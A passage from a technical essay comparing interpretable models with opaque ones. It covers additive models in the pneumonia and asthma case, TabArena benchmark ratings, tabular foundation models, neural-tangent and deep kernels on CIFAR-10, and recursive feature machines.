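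The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. They decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate.

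Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets two decades later. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent had died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For the readmission problem, they trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
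| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, which matters because the 1990s project had given up networks. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk on this work, describes the additive model as equal in accuracy to the best of the old networks. The paper itself reports that those networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, while the additive model beat it by 0.014, so the networks may have been slightly ahead. They were also small by today's standards.

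The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see it in the graph of the asthma term. Caruana and colleagues wrote that an expert could repair the model by deleting that term, so that asthma no longer affected the score, or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push everyone's predicted risk up or down.

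Test data can't show whether such a repair is right. The test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care and survived, so the repaired model would probably have a slightly worse AUC, even though it would be safer to use. To make the repair, a doctor has to first see the pattern and then know why it exists.

The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. No values fell between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance,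 and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently or might be an artefact. Boosted trees presumably learn similar jumps, which go unnoticed.

### The gap on 51 data sets

Two hospital data sets are too few to show how additive models compare in general. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark that they planned to keep updating. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51, discarding duplicates, data that wasn't really tabular, and tasks that nobody would need to solve. They tested 16 kinds of model, in most cases with 200 random settings as well as the default, and used about 15 years of computing time. EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for their own method, so EBM is less likely to have lost because of poor tuning.

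TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. It compares models in pairs on each data set, and the one with the lower error wins. A model rated d points above another should beat it on a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the data sets, so a model with a 400-point lead should win on 91 percent of them. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

Elo depends only on which model wins, so a tiny advantage on every data set would produce a huge rating. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, averaged over the data sets. If a model has an error of 0.10 and the best method has 0.08, the improvability is 20 percent. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. On this scale, going from logistic regression to the additive model on the pneumonia data reduces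 the error by 9 percent, although the AUC rises by only 0.014.

The following comparison uses the best version of each of three models. LightGBM is a widely used ensemble of boosted trees, and RealMLP is a carefully tuned neural network.

| Model, tuned and ensembled | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 80 percent of data sets, and RealMLP should beat EBM on about 83 percent. But the improvability figures imply, very roughly, that EBM's errors were only 7 percent larger than LightGBM's and 9 percent larger than RealMLP's. EBM was still better than a tuned random forest, which had a rating of 1201, and it was the best of all the methods on one data set.

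The EBM in the table is also somewhat less readable than a single EBM, because it combines the predictions of several EBMs with different settings. An average of additive models is additive if one averages their scores, but not exactly if one averages their probabilities. A tuned EBM that was not combined with others had a rating of 1236 and an improvability of 15.0 percent.

The gap probably varies from table to table. TabArena's data sets cover the strength of concrete and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, as well as diabetes and home equity loans. Physical measurements can be much less noisy than data about people, and if the argument from noise is correct, complicated models should gain more on them. A hospital may therefore lose less than the average of 14 percent by choosing an EBM, as Caruana and colleagues' results suggest, but this isn't guaranteed.

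### Tabular foundation models

The strongest opaque models for tables are now *tabular foundation models*, which are neural networks already trained on a vast number of other tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report from the company Prior Labs, describes one such model, a transformer trained entirely on artificial tables. Prior Labs then released a second version with some extra training on 43 real tables. To use the network, a hospital gives it the whole table of past patients together with the new patient. The network passes information between rows and between columns and outputs a prediction without changing its weights. It has no age curve to inspect, because the effect of age can depend on every other column and on every patient in the table.

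In 2025, foundation models led mainly on small data sets, but they soon led the leaderboard as a whole. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that copied the official ratings on 10 June 2026, lists the foundation model TabPFN-3 at 1673, LightGBM at 1433, xRFM (a kernel machine that learns features) at 1350 and EBM at 1272. Without any tuning, TabPFN-3 was 401 points ahead of EBM and should beat it on 91 percent of data sets. EBM was 161 points behind LightGBM, compared with 240 a year earlier, but Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so it isn't clear that EBM really gained on LightGBM.

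The leaders changed again within months. *TabFM* (2026) introduced a foundation model that won about 76 percent of its head-to-head comparisons with TabPFN-3. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), also from September, reports a lead of 84 points over TabFM and notes that the top ten consisted entirely of foundation models and automated systems that combine many models. In October, a table in *Thinking in Depth* (2026) showed TabFM 400 points above LightGBM. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on the same 51 data sets. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular came first, 815 points above LightGBM.

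Improvability shows more clearly how much the competition changed. LightGBM's improvability rose from 8.3 percent in 2025 to 21.6 percent in the November table because the best available error had fallen. If EBM's errors are still about 7 percent larger than LightGBM's, its improvability would now be around 27 percent, and its errors would be about 30 percent larger than those of Kumo-Tabular, which has an improvability of 4.4 percent. These estimates are rough because averages over data sets don't combine exactly. By the same kind of calculation, the best network's errors in 2025 were some 9 percent smaller than EBM's, so the capability gap for additive models appears to have about tripled since then.

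TabArena may overstate how well foundation models perform on real tables, because it covers only data in which the rows are independent and a random split into training and test sets makes sense. Many real tables aren't like that. For example, a hospital trains a model on last year's patients and uses it to make predictions about next year's. *Beyond IID* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks mostly consist of tasks on which foundation models already excel, and introduces a broader benchmark that includes time-ordered and grouped data.

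It would help to know in advance which tables need an opaque model. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) looked for properties of TabArena's data sets, such as size, missing values and redundancy between columns, that predict when foundation models beat other models. Only one property had a robust association with the performance gap, and it didn't help to predict the winner on a data set left out of the analysis. With only 51 data sets, the study may have missed other associations. For now, the practical way for a hospital to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using an EBM is to train both an EBM and an opaque model on its own data.

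### Attempts to close the gap

One idea is to learn better curves. A neural additive model has a small neural network for each input and adds up their outputs, and training adjusts all the networks together. The networks can be arbitrarily complicated, because a person only has to look at the curve each one produces. But more flexible curves don't fix the transplant example, because the model still adds up a separate effect for each input. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) note in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* that neural additive models perform worse than opaque models, even simple neural networks that can mix inputs.

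Thielmann and colleagues tried to fix this with NAMformer, which adds up a curve for each input and one more term, the output of a transformer that takes all the inputs. During training they randomly switch off some of the terms, so that each curve has to be a sensible predictor by itself. NAMformer was as accurate as an ordinary transformer for tables. They class it as interpretable, but that is generous because the transformer term can change any prediction by any amount and is as hard to interpret as the model that NAMformer was supposed to replace. If the asthma pattern were in that term, correcting the asthma curve wouldn't remove it.

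*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a more readable compromise called CALM, which can use several curves for one input and chooses between them with simple conditions. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A model with a single curve for the hour would average these effects.

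CALM finds its conditions by first training an opaque model, an ensemble of boosted trees. It then identifies inputs whose effect in that ensemble varies a lot from case to case, and splits the data where this reduces the variation most. It keeps the splits that matter and fits the final curves to the real data. Since a curve can depend on two conditions, CALM can express some three-way effects. In one artificial test, it explained 99 percent of the variation in an outcome that depended on three inputs jointly, compared with 71 percent for an EBM with pairs and 48 percent for an EBM without them.

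The results on 24 real data sets were more modest. Where boosted trees beat a single-input additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. But an EBM with pairs was more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 24 data sets and less accurate on only one. CALM's main advantage is that people can read it. In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54 percent of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves, but 34 percent using an EBM-style curve with heat maps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65 and 31 percent. The study was small and didn't vary the order of the two models, so practice may have affected the results. Even so, it casts doubt on the common assumption, which Caruana and colleagues shared, that drawing a pair term as a heat map makes it readable.

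Another approach is to choose an EBM's interactions better. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) fits a foundation model to the data and uses a post-hoc method to find which groups of two or three inputs jointly affect the model's predictions. It then adds the most frequent groups to an EBM as extra terms. Post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful, but that matters less here because they only suggest terms for the EBM, whose own predictions researchers can test directly.

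Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small data sets, ranking nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of their own idea. On regression tasks, their main version had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's usual search. In a separate comparison on regression data, an EBM with four of the chosen interactions had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of the boosted-tree method XGBoost at 3.3 but behind the foundation model TabPFN at 1.6. Ranks don't measure how large the differences in error were. The data sets had fewer than ten inputs each, so there were at most 36 pairs to choose from. Choosing well should matter more with hundreds of inputs, but the method would also need much more computation.

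### When correlated inputs make curves misleading

An additive model's curves show exactly how it reaches its predictions, but they can still mislead people about the world. The asthma curve did so because the data left out why asthmatic patients survived. Correlated inputs can cause a different problem even when no such information is missing.

Suppose two blood tests give the same result for every patient in the data, and a high result on both raises a patient's score by 1. The model could give the whole point to the first test, or half a point to each. It could also give +3 to the first test and −2 to the second, which would make a high result on the second test appear protective. All three models make identical predictions for these patients, so we can't use accuracy to decide which curves to believe. Their predictions would differ only for a patient whose two results differed.

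The same thing happens when the relationship is looser or curved. Statisticians call this *concurvity*, meaning that some function of one input is close to a sum of functions of the others. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) illustrates it with artificial data in which the outcome was known to depend directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, and input 5 was almost exactly the square of input 3. A neural additive model that used the three correct inputs had an average error of 0.528, and one that used input 3 in place of input 5 had an error of 0.539. Random noise in the outcome made an error below about 0.5 impossible. The two models are another example of the *Rashomon* effect. Someone who saw only the second would conclude that input 3 directly affects the outcome and that input 5 is irrelevant.

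Some researchers add a penalty during training that discourages correlation between curves. When two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model drop one of them, which gives a tidier graph, but the choice is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also built an example in which the penalty removed much of the linear correlation between two curves but left a nonlinear dependence, so a reader still couldn't separate the two effects. They recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

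The readmission model scored one patient who had been admitted 40 times in total, including 19 times in the last year, 10 times in the last six months and 4 times in the last three. These four counts added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the patient's score, together tripling the model's predicted odds of readmission. This combined effect is meaningful, but the way the model divides it among the counts is partly arbitrary because they overlap, since every visit in the last three months is also a visit in the last year. EBMs tend to share the effect among correlated inputs because training takes only a small step on each input before moving to the next. That avoids extreme splits like +3 and −2, but it can also make an important cause look like several minor ones.

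Correlation also complicates repairs like the one for asthma. If the hospital had deleted the asthma column before training, some of the false protection could have moved to the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are both more common among people with asthma. A doctor would be less likely to recognise it there. Correcting the model after training is safer because the asthma curve shows most of the pattern. But the other curves may already contain part of it, so a doctor who redraws the asthma curve also needs to check those for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

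## Kernels derived from infinitely wide networks, tested on images

Additive models are poorly suited to photographs because they need inputs that are meaningful individually, and single pixels aren't. Some researchers have instead tried kernel machines, which compare a new input with the training examples. The most accurate ones use a measure of similarity derived from the mathematics of neural networks. They are analyzable in that people can derive their behaviour mathematically, but their computation can't be read like a rule list. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, the record accuracy for kernel machines rose from 77 percent in 2019 to 94.5 percent in 2024, about one point below a comparable network. The last few points came from letting the similarities change during training.

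### Kernel regression with three examples

Kernel regression chooses the coefficients in the kernel machine's formula, f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), so that the model gives the right answer on every training example. That makes n linear equations with n unknowns, and the solution is

α = K⁻¹y,

where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples (the kernel matrix) and y is the list of correct answers. In practice, people often use α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where the small constant λ stops the model from fitting noisy answers exactly.

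Suppose the training examples are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with answers 3, 0 and 6, and similarity halves with each unit of distance. The equations are

- α₁ + ½α₂ + ¼α₃ = 3
- ½α₁ + α₂ + ½α₃ = 0
- ¼α₁ + ½α₂ + α₃ = 6

and the solution is α = (4, −6, 8). A new input at position 3 has similarities of ⅛, ¼ and ½ to the three examples, so the model predicts 0.5 − 1.5 + 4 = 3.

Each coefficient depends on the other examples as well as its own. The middle example has an answer of 0 but a coefficient of −6, which cancels the 2 and 4 that its two neighbours contribute at that position.

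To classify images, one fits a separate set of coefficients for each class and picks the class with the largest output. The accuracy then depends on the choice of K. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reported an accuracy of only 57.4 percent on it with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which measures the distance between two photographs pixel by pixel.

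### How a wide network turns into a kernel

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues described a better measure of similarity, the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). It comes from approximating a network by a straight line around its random starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰) gⱼ(x).

Here f₀ is the untrained network, θⱼ is the jth weight, θⱼ⁰ is its starting value, and gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with θⱼ.

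Now train the network for one small step on an example x′ where its output is too high by e. Gradient descent changes weight j by −η·e·gⱼ(x′), where η is the step size. The output for some other input x therefore changes by −η·e·K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′).

This sum is the NTK. Two photographs are similar if adjusting the same weights affects the outputs for both.

For example, suppose a network has one neuron and outputs a·ReLU(wx), with a = 1 and w = 2. The output's rates of change with respect to a and w are 2 and 1 at x = 1, and 6 and 3 at x = 3, so the similarity is 2·6 + 1·3 = 15. At x = −1 the neuron outputs zero and both rates are zero, so training on x = 3 would change the output at x = 1 but not at x = −1.

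In an ordinary network, the rates gⱼ change as the weights change, so the kernel changes during training. But the wider the layers, the less each weight has to move relative to its size. At infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training and doesn't depend on the random starting weights. The network's outputs u on the training examples then follow du/dt = −K(u − y), and training ends at the kernel regression solution.

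Arora, Du and colleagues proved a version of this for networks of finite width in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). For any given test input, the trained network's prediction is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the kernel's. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. The network's output must start close to zero, and the width must exceed a polynomial in the number of training examples and several other quantities.

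Training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network also amounts to kernel regression, but with a different kernel, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. For one layer of ReLU neurons and two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, this kernel is proportional to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. That expression equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs. Computing the kernel for a deeper network involves repeating a similar calculation at each layer.

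These formulas let us calculate the whole course of training in advance. The error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix (a pattern of errors that keeps its shape as it shrinks) falls as e^(−λt), where λ is now the matching eigenvalue. Training reaches the same final answer from any starting point, and the same matrices give an estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. No comparable theory exists for a network of ordinary width trained in the ordinary way.

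A single prediction is still a sum over all 50,000 training photographs, so none of this makes it readable. A list of the largest terms would accurately reflect the model's computation, but large terms often cancel each other, as in the example with three points, so a large term isn't necessarily a reason for the prediction.

### The CIFAR-10 record for fixed kernels

Arora and colleagues also worked out how to calculate the NTK exactly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Their best kernel came from an 11-layer design that averages over all positions at the end. It classified 77.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, 10 percentage points better than earlier fixed kernels. The matching finite network got 82.9 percent, so the kernel made about a third more errors, even though they had trained the network without several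 standard techniques to make the comparison fair.

Depth also helped the networks more than the kernel. Without the averaging step, the kernel was more accurate than the network with three layers (64.5 percent to 60.0) but less accurate with 21 layers (64.1 percent to 75.6).

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared finite networks with their kernels, changing one part of the training at a time. Fully connected networks did worse than their kernels, mainly because the random starting weights made their outputs erratic, and averaging the outputs of several networks closed that gap. Convolutional networks with the averaging step did better than their kernels. Large training steps and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), both ordinary practices, improved the finite networks but broke their correspondence with the kernel.

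*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a table with some of that study's results, which show how much these practices matter. All of the models were trained on augmented data, which includes altered copies of the photographs. An ensemble of kernels reached 84.8 percent accuracy. The network reached 84.4 percent when it was trained with small steps and no weight decay, which resembles what the theory assumes, and 86.7 percent with large steps and weight decay.

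Lee and colleagues also found that NNGP kernels usually outperform NTKs, even though NNGP kernels correspond to training only the last layer. The NTK doesn't seem to capture whatever finite networks gain by training their earlier layers.

Shankar and colleagues dropped the NTK and built a kernel directly from the operations in a simple convolutional network:

1. Compare every pixel in one photograph with every pixel in the other, which gives about a million similarities.
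2. In place of a convolution, replace each similarity with the sum of the similarities between matching pixels in the surrounding 3 × 3 squares.
3. In place of the neurons' nonlinear function, pass each similarity through a formula like the one for the NNGP.
4. In place of pooling, average the similarities between each 2 × 2 block in one photograph and each 2 × 2 block in the other.
5. Repeat until a single number is left.

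Their best kernel reached 89.8 percent when they added a mirror image of every training photograph. The corresponding network reached 93.4 percent with mirror images and 96.0 percent when they also added other kinds of altered copies. The kernels also relied heavily on whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels. Without it, a five-layer kernel fell from 85.8 to 77.7 percent, while the matching network fell only from 89.8 to 87.8, presumably because its early layers could adapt to the raw pixels.

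Adlam and colleagues then trained a tuned version of this kernel on a million photographs, expanding the training set 20-fold by adding altered copies. Accuracy rose to 91.2 percent, the record for a fixed kernel. The error rate of 8.8 percent was still more than twice the 4 percent of the best network in the comparison.

### Why ImageNet and language are out of reach

The kernel matrix contains a similarity for every pair of training photographs, and calculating each similarity starts with comparing every pair of pixels. Calculating the largest matrices for CIFAR-10 took Shankar and colleagues about 1,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time. Networks can train on augmented data, which includes altered copies of the photographs, with little extra computation because they process the copies one batch at a time. With a kernel, using 100 copies of every photograph makes the matrix 10,000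 times larger and can make the equations a million times slower to solve.

The biggest matrix that Adlam and colleagues computed covered five million images from CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial photographs made by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Storing each pair only once takes 12.5 trillion similarities, or about 100 terabytes. They tried less demanding approximations on a matrix for 1.6 million images, but all of them lost a lot of accuracy. Using less precise numbers is also difficult, because Lee and colleagues found that rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can start to degrade convolutional kernels with as few as 10,000 examples.

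ImageNet, the best-known large test of image recognition, has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224 × 224 pixels. That is 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so computing each similarity takes about 2,400 times as much work. ImageNet also has about 400 times as many pairs of images. Adlam and colleagues put the computing time for a CIFAR-10 kernel at around 300 GPU hours, which implies nearly 300 million GPU hours for ImageNet, or about 33,000 years on a single GPU.

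They tested the kernel on Tiny ImageNet instead, which has 100,000 training photographs at 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The kernel scored 44.7 percent, between two modern networks that other researchers had tested without augmentation, at 43.1 and 45.4 percent. The result is encouraging, but leaving out augmentation favours the kernel, because networks can use augmentation with little extra computation.

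There is no similar result for language. Researchers have derived kernels for the attention layers in transformers, but none of these studies tested one on text. Size is an obstacle, because a language model learns from every word or word fragment in its training text, and an exact kernel matrix for a trillion of them would take up about four trillion terabytes.

### Small data sets

When data are scarce, the amount of computation kernels need hardly matters, and they have sometimes beaten networks. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, a second 2019 paper by Arora, Du and colleagues, compared a convolutional NTK with a 34-layer network, training both on small samples from CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel's accuracy was 36.6 percent and the network's was 33.2 percent. The kernel was ahead at every sample size from 10 to 640, but the network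 was slightly ahead at 1,280. On 90 small tabular datasets, an NTK averaged 82.0 percent accuracy, compared with 81.6 percent for random forests and about 81 percent for finite networks.

Both results weakened when Shankar and colleagues retested them. A simple convolutional network did badly on the small samples at first, but it beat the kernels after the researchers added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. On the 90 tables, they chose each kernel's settings by testing on four held-out portions of the data instead of one. An ordinary Gaussian kernel then averaged 83.4 percent and the NTK 83.2. Neither paper compared kernels with the tabular foundation models that now lead such benchmarks.

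The results in biology are stronger. Adlam and colleagues used kernels to predict how well mutated versions of a viral protein would work, which matters for gene therapy. They tested six ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. The kernel beat the best published result on three, in one case with a rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.48, and was slightly worse on the other three. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, the kernel had an average precision of 0.265. Comparable networks had 0.202 and 0.227, though the best network of any kind had 0.301.

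### Why the gap should grow on harder tasks

The kernels described so far fix the similarities between inputs without using any labels, so they can't do *feature learning*, which means adapting the representation of the input to the task during training. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved how much this can limit a kernel in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating two inputs together doesn't change their similarity. Then learning a function of degree k takes on the order of dᵏ examples. With many fewer, the kernel can at best fit the lower-degree part of the function. If there is no such part, as with x₁³ − 3x₁, it does no better than always guessing the average.

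With d = 100 and k = 3, that is on the order of a million examples. A rotation-invariant kernel needs this many because it has no preferred directions, so it can't concentrate on a few inputs. There are 161,700 products of three different inputs out of 100, and the kernel needs enough data to tell them all apart, even if only one matters.

A network can sometimes avoid this by learning in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied inputs made up of d entries that are each +1 or −1. Suppose the answer depends on only three of them:

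z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The three entries that matter are unknown in advance. Any fixed kernel that can learn this function for every choice of the three needs on the order of d³ examples, which is again about a million for d = 100. A two-layer network needs only on the order of d examples, or some multiple of 100.

The network succeeds because learning each term helps it learn the next. At first, z₁ is the only single entry that correlates with the answer, so the weights on it grow. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ starts to affect training and the weights on z₂ grow, and then the same happens with z₃. Someone searching by hand could do the same by checking 100 single entries, then 99 products with z₁, then 98 products with z₁z₂, or 297 candidates instead of 161,700. Abbe and colleagues simulated a four-term staircase with d = 100 and a network of 100 neurons, and the network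 learned the terms in order of degree.

The advantage disappears without the lower-order terms. The product z₁z₂z₃ by itself is the same three-condition problem that additive models with pair terms fail on, and a network of this kind can't learn it from on the order of d examples either. In general, the network can learn a function from that many examples only if the function's terms can be arranged so that each one introduces at most one new entry. This condition is almost sufficient, but a few functions with special symmetries meet it and the network still can't learn them.

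The theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues covers the NTKs of fully connected networks of any depth, but not convolutional kernels, which aren't rotation-invariant. Abbe and colleagues assume random, independent entries, a smooth nonlinear function instead of ReLU, fresh examples at every training step, and a number of relevant entries that stays fixed as d grows. Both theorems describe how the amount of data required grows as d becomes large, so "on the order of" can leave out a large constant factor.

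Photographs don't meet these conditions. They are far from evenly spread, and convolutional kernels have the importance of neighbouring pixels built in. If the result for spheres did apply, it would limit a rotation-invariant kernel trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to linear functions, because each photograph has 3,072 numbers and 3,072² is over nine million. The theorems are better read as explaining when fixed kernels fall behind. If a task depends on combinations of k inputs that must be learned from the data, and simpler combinations help to find them, the amount of data a kernel requires multiplies by d each time k rises by one, while the amount a network requires still grows only in proportion to d.

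Another way to look for a growing gap is to measure how fast error falls as the training set grows. Error often follows a power law in the number of examples, much as pretraining loss does in compute, and a model with a worse exponent falls further behind with more data.

Adlam and colleagues measured these exponents for three kernels on CIFAR-5m. The kernels followed power laws across four to five orders of magnitude, and the more elaborate ones had larger exponents. The researchers didn't fit curves for matching networks, so we can't tell from these results whether networks improve faster. One comparison suggests that the gap doesn't always widen. After training on 1.6 million of the artificial photographs in CIFAR-5m, one kernel classified 89.1 percent of the real CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 89.0 percent for an 18-layer network that other researchers had trained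 on CIFAR-5m. However, the conditions weren't matched, and the quality of the artificial photographs may limit both figures.

### Kernels whose similarities can change

If fixed similarities are the problem, a kernel machine that learns them should do better. Recursive feature machines are one attempt at this, and *deep kernel machines* are another. A fixed kernel calculates a table of similarities at each layer from the table at the layer below. A deep kernel machine treats these tables as adjustable and trains them to maximise

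log P(y | G_L) − ν Σ D(G_ℓ, K(G_ℓ₋₁)).

The first term measures how well the top table, G_L, predicts the labels. In the second, K(G_ℓ₋₁) is the table that the fixed kernel would calculate at layer ℓ, and D measures how far the learned table G_ℓ is from it. A very large ν recovers the fixed kernel, while a small ν lets training assign two photographs of dogs a higher similarity than their pixels alone would give.

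Full tables for 50,000 photographs would be far too large, so these models learn tables for a few hundred to a few thousand artificial reference examples at each layer and compare real photographs with those examples. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reached 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way.

Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024), in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, improved on this in two ways. At every training step, they replaced each learned table with a random one whose average equals the learned table. This discourages the model from fitting the training data too closely, and it raised accuracy from 93.7 to 94.5 percent. They also made the calculations stable enough to run in lower precision, which is about five times faster and allowed much longer training.

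The table compares their model with a neural network of the same architecture, trained with two different optimisers. CIFAR-100 is a similar test with 100 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed kernel | 91.2% | 68.2% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% | 72.1% |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Neural network, Adam or AdamW | 94.6% | 74.1% |
| Neural network, SGD with weight decay | 95.4% | 79.4% |

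Milsom and colleagues conclude that it is increasingly likely that fixed kernels lag behind networks mainly because they don't learn features. The results support this, but the comparison with the best fixed kernels isn't controlled, since the architectures and numerical methods also differ.

The kernel machine ties with the Adam-trained network, but SGD is the stronger optimiser for this kind of network, so the last row is the fairest measure of the capability gap. The gap grows from 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to 4.1 on the harder CIFAR-100, but it barely changes in relative terms, because the kernel machine makes 18 percent more errors than the network on CIFAR-10 and 20 percent more on CIFAR-100. The kernel machine also took about 260 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 45 for the network, and a full run had 1,200 passes.

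Learning the similarities also makes the model harder to analyse. With fixed similarities, fitting the model means solving one system of linear equations with one solution. Learning them takes many gradual adjustments, much like training a network, and some runs failed with numerical errors when Milsom and colleagues left out their stabilising techniques. Each layer also has learned numbers that work much like a convolutional network's filters. After training, the predictions still follow from standard formulas, but mathematicians can no longer write down in advance which similarities the model will learn.

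## Kernel machines that learn features

A deep kernel machine learns a table of similarities at every layer. A *recursive feature machine* (RFM) is simpler because it keeps an ordinary kernel and learns only how much each input should count when the kernel compares two examples. RFMs are partly analyzable in both senses, because people can read which inputs the model relies on and mathematicians can derive some of what it will learn. But each prediction is still a sum over thousands of training examples, and nobody can read a sum that long. RFMs were among the most accurate methods on tabular data in 2025, but pretrained foundation models have since become much more accurate.

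### Reweighting the inputs

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the method, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine by solving the usual linear equations. In the first round, every input counts equally.
2. At each training example, calculate the gradient of the model's prediction, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each input. Then combine the gradients into a table, M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where n is the number of training examples.
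3. Replace the squared distance between any two examples x and z with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), and go back to step 1.

The table M is the *average gradient outer product* (AGOP). Each number on its diagonal is the average squared rate of change for one input. Each number off the diagonal is the average product of two inputs' rates. These off-diagonal numbers let the model stretch distances along a combination of inputs, such as the difference between two blood tests.

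Suppose the four training examples are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The right answer is −1 if the first input is 0 and +1 if it is 1, so the second input is irrelevant. Let the similarity between two examples be 2^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Solving the equations gives coefficients of −4/3 for the two examples with an answer of −1 and +4/3 for the other two.

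At every corner, the prediction changes at a rate of 1.39 with the first input and either 0.46 or −0.46 with the second. The second rate isn't zero because predictions fade towards zero with distance from the training examples in any direction. The products of the two rates cancel out across the corners, so M has 1.39² = 1.92 and 0.46² = 0.21 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table shows what happens to a new example at (1, 3), where the right answer is +1.

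| Round | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

In round 1, the new example is far from all the training examples, so the prediction is close to zero. By round 4, the second input has almost no effect on the model, so (1, 3) counts as nearly identical to (1, 0) and (1, 1).

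Fixed kernels need so much data on some tasks because they treat all input directions alike, whereas the AGOP gives some directions more weight. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows that the AGOP can identify the directions that matter even when the first kernel machine fits poorly and captures mainly the low-degree part of the target function. The next round amplifies those directions and leaves the others essentially unchanged.

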